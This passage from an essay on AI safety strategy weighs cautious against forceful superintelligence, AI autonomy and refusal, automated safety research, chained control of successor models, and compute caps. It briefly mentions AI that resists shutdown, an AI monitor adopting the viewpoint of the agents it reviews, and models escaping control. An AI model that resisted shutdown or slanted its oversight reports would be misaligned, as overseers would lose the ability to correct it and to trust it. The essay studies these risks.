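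Some people want to move quickly to a wise superintelligence that would stop everyone else's dangerous systems. A cautious AI could not do this, because stopping those systems would require force against people who object, which caution and multilateralism rule out. A cautious AI might also fall behind reckless ones or hesitate in an emergency. Designers would therefore have to choose between an AI that protects the world by force and one that would do less harm if people had misjudged it.

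They would also have to decide how far an AI should follow its own judgement. Aguirre points out that a chatbot which refuses to help make a poison, even when one of its developer's employees asks, isn't fully under human control, though most people are glad it refuses. Suleyman wants AI to stay subordinate to human interests. According to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of ‘Rights’*, in September 2026 he criticised Anthropic for telling its Claude models that they might deserve moral consideration, which he thinks could make them harder to shut down. An AI that always obeyed would be safer if its own judgement was bad, but more dangerous in the hands of a murderer or a tyrant. Schwitzgebel proposes a middle course, an AI that could disagree with people and refuse to take part but wouldn't impose its opinion on them.

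### AI that does safety research

Safety research might be the skill people most want AI to develop early. AI systems could test other models, look for hidden goals and invent better training methods while they are still weak enough to control. Carlsmith thinks people will probably have to automate this work, because human-only safety research would fall behind increasingly automated AI development. Drexler also hopes superintelligent services will help solve the problem of controlling AGI.

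It is hard to give an AI this ability without making it more dangerous in other ways. A system that can design experiments, write training code and interpret a neural network can use the same skills to make AI more capable. Skill at AI research would also do more than any other ability to help a savant with bad goals fill its gaps. Developers could reduce the danger by using systems that only propose and criticise experiments while people run them, though this would be slower.

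People would also have to check the results. They can score an AI on how well it detects faults they planted, but they have no known answer to check against when it predicts whether a future superintelligence will keep its promises. METR had a milder version of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose records it was reading. An automated researcher could produce hundreds of plausible papers with the same bias, and humans might take years to notice.

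Carlsmith warns that the first well-behaved systems might have no adequate plan for controlling their successors. Developers might then build more capable systems in the hope of getting a better plan, and continue until they built one they couldn't control. Aguirre illustrates the problem by imagining a fern that tries to run General Motors. A first-grader who likes the fern writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes instructions for a third-grader, and so on up to the company's chief executive. Each step might seem to work, but the company won't end up doing what the fern wants.

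Even if each step is fairly reliable, the risk of failure adds up. If each of ten generations of AI had a 95 percent chance of passing on what people intended, and one failure was enough to lose it, the chance that all ten succeeded would be only about 60 percent. People can reduce this risk by testing each generation, comparing the advice of independently built systems and stopping when the results disagree, but developers in a race are unlikely to take the time.

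### Slowing down

Amodei, whom Häggström had criticised for favouring acceleration, called for restraint in September 2026. According to the news agency ANI, his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. This is the only one of the three steps a company can take alone. It would make problems easier to find but would not by itself slow AI development.

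Aguirre argues that if people wait until they can build superintelligence safely, nearly everyone will still benefit from it, but if they rush and fail, they may lose everything. He admits that cures for some diseases will come later, which he calls "a real cost", but he expects scientists with good narrow tools to achieve much of what people want from AGI in the meantime. As Bostrom points out, the people who die waiting won't benefit. Still, if a delay of a few years substantially lowers the risk of extinction, it will harm them much less than extinction would harm everyone.

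A slowdown would have to cover the companies and countries that don't want one. Aguirre's answer is the cap on computing. Only a handful of companies make the chips that advanced AI needs, so governments could check compliance without watching everybody who owns a computer. But AI methods keep getting more efficient. He cites a study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems improved at the same rate, a system that needed about a hundred times the permitted computing when the cap was set would fit within it five years later. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, or replace it with limits on what AI systems can do.
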